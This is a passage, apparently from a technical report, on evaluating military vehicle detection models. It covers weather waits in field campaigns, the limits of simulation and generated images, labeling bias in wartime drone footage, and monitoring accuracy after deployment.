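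Waiting for weather can take longer than filming. Suppose fog forms at a site on one morning in ten. A team then has a 35% chance of getting no fog in a ten-day campaign, and would have to stay for 29 days to be 95% sure of at least one foggy morning. Foggy mornings often come in runs, which makes a long wait more likely. One foggy morning is also too few, and collecting five would take 50 days on average, with vehicles, crews and cameras standing by.

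A permanent camera site, like the Army's plots for buried objects, can keep recording until the needed weather arrives. Waiting with a few parked vehicles is cheaper than waiting with a full campaign team, but the background never changes. A team could use a permanent site to record rare weather and short campaigns to cover varied terrain.

### What simulation can stand in for

Simulation can produce combinations of conditions that a team would wait months to film. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on 200 simulated desert images and added artificial rain to its test images. Poster and colleagues describe an earlier project that generated new thermal scenes from real recordings in the DSIAC collection and atmospheric data from the time of recording. Weather measurements make a field campaign more valuable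 because they can support such simulations.

Image generators rely less on physics. Fokkinga and colleagues generated images of military vehicles using prompts that included snow-covered areas, dust storms, heat shimmer and "thermal imaging effects". A generator can make a picture look thermal without calculating how warm the engine or the ground would be. Such pictures may still help in training, but they are poor evidence that a thermal detector works at night.

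Simulation is most useful for changing one condition while keeping the others fixed. STORE's partners could simulate the two combinations they did not film, Norway from the air and France from the ground. They could also simulate the two they did film and compare the scores with those on the real images. If the scores differed widely, the partners would have little reason to trust the simulated scores for the missing combinations.

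Even a simulation that passes this check includes only the problems its programmers thought of. Few programmers would have included the exposure failure that spoiled one camera's images on the coldest day of the Quebec forest trial. Ernie Hugh, the tropic center's technical director, told Henderson that modeling has its place but that the tropics have repeatedly exposed critical failures and design problems.

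### Wartime footage

Footage from a war shows things that are hard to stage, including real camouflage, wrecks, damaged roads and crews trying to hide, and there is a lot of it. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine to train AI for drones.

The main weakness of wartime footage as test material is that nobody knows where all the vehicles were. Suppose a set of images contains 100 trucks and the labelers notice 70. A detector finds 63 of those and 6 of the 30 the labelers missed. Its measured probability of detection is 63 ÷ 70, or 90%, but the true figure is 69%. The 6 unlabeled trucks it found would count as false alarms. In a field campaign, position receivers on the vehicles prevent this error.

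War footage is also a biased sample of the conditions. Drones rarely fly in thick fog or heavy icing. Units are more likely to keep video of a target than of empty fields, so the footage gives a poor estimate of false alarms per square kilometer. Clips usually lack weather measurements, although a team could estimate them afterward from the time, the place and nearby weather stations. A large archive from Ukraine would be much more valuable for a model that will be used in similar conditions than for one that will be used in the Philippines.

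### Monitoring after fielding

Once a system is in use, every flight tests it in conditions that no test site can fully match. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed during use that accuracy dropped when the weather changed. If people review each detection and record whether it was right, the unit can track precision by terrain and weather with little extra work.

Missed targets are much harder to count, because nobody reviews images in which the model reported nothing. A unit could check a random sample of them, but if one in a thousand contains a missed truck, reviewers would need to examine about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Cloud or leaves may also hide the truck from the reviewers. An easier method is to drive the unit's own trucks, fitted with position receivers, through the area during routine flights and count how often the model finds them. This works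 only if the trucks resemble the enemy's vehicles and their crews take similar care to stay hidden.

Monitoring also comes too late for the first missions, when conditions are most likely to differ from the training data. A unit can reduce this risk by running the model for its first weeks without acting on its output, while analysts search the same images independently. This saves no labor, but it produces labeled local images for the next round of training.
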